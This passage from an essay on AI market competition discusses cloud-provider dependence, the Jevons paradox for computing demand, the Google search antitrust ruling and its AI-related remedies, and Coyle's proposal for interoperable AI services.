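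Independence from the large technology companies is sometimes hard to judge. Barnett counts CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, among the alternatives to Microsoft, and OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March 2025. AI Now says CoreWeave is heavily indebted and depends almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its business. Both could be true, but a supplier that relies on Microsoft's orders puts less pressure on Microsoft's prices.

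AI Now's argument also has a weakness, in that almost any outcome seems to fit it. The cloud companies can charge for a limited supply if computing power stays scarce, and their costs fall if models become more efficient. The claim about efficiency depends on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. Suppose a new model needs half as much computing for each request. If people make three times as many requests, total demand for computing rises by half. If they make only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter, and some of the new data centers stand idle.

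Demand has kept up so far. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in the second quarter of 2026 that they could not meet it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the shortage to last through 2027. Both chief executives have a reason to sound confident about their spending. According to Evans's slides, Mark Zuckerberg has said that the "very worst case" would be that Meta had built a couple of years too early. A company with a large advertising business could manage that, but it would still be a loss, and AI Now's claim leaves out this outcome.

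Even if the cloud owners profit, they could lose control of the products people use. Google could earn money from Anthropic's growth while people ask Claude the questions they once typed into Google. Google's shareholders might not mind, but the company would no longer decide what those people see, and it could not sell advertisements beside the answers.

### The Google search case

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, over the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The court heard that Google had paid Apple to be the default on the iPhone, and Posner suggests that one aim may have been to keep Apple from building its own search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising.

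The government then asked for remedies that covered AI. According to Barnett, it first wanted Google to sell its investments in AI developers and make no new ones. By March 2025 it had dropped that demand and asked only that Google report every AI investment to the authorities, including those that ordinary merger rules would not cover. Barnett considers even this excessive because the market is so young that no one could yet show harm to competition.

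No witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing in spring 2025 it was a central subject. Apple executives attributed a fall in searches through the company's Safari browser to the growing use of AI tools, a report that Barnett also cites.

In his decision of September 2, 2025, Mehta treated AI companies as the most serious challengers Google had faced in years, because they had the money and technology to compete. Partly for that reason, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, but he barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He also worried that Google could use the same methods to dominate AI, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government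 appealed soon afterward.

In his ruling, Mehta relied on the same evidence as Barnett, the rise of OpenAI, but reached a different conclusion. He thought that new competition justified a milder remedy, but he still acted early to protect that competition. However, the remedy's rules about contracts with phone makers do not stop Google from putting its AI on its own search page, the advantage that most concerns the AI Now Institute.

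Coyle has proposed a rule for this kind of bundling. She argues that someone who subscribes to Microsoft's office software should be able to use Google's language model in it, just as phone companies must connect calls to one another's customers and a bank's cash machines serve people who bank elsewhere. Only the connections between models and other services would have to be open. The rule would not require the models themselves to work alike, since even their makers don't fully understand them.

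Coyle bases her proposal partly on the antitrust case over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows, which Barnett also accepts as economically sound. Microsoft had included the browser at no extra charge and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape, which made a competing browser, from reaching customers. Coyle would have the government open the connections now, while Barnett first wants evidence that a company at least as efficient as the incumbent is being shut out. Waiting for that evidence makes the government less likely to interfere with a useful product, but it can take too long. By the time the appeals court ruled against Microsoft in 2001, AOL had already bought Netscape, and AOL later withdrew the Netscape browser.
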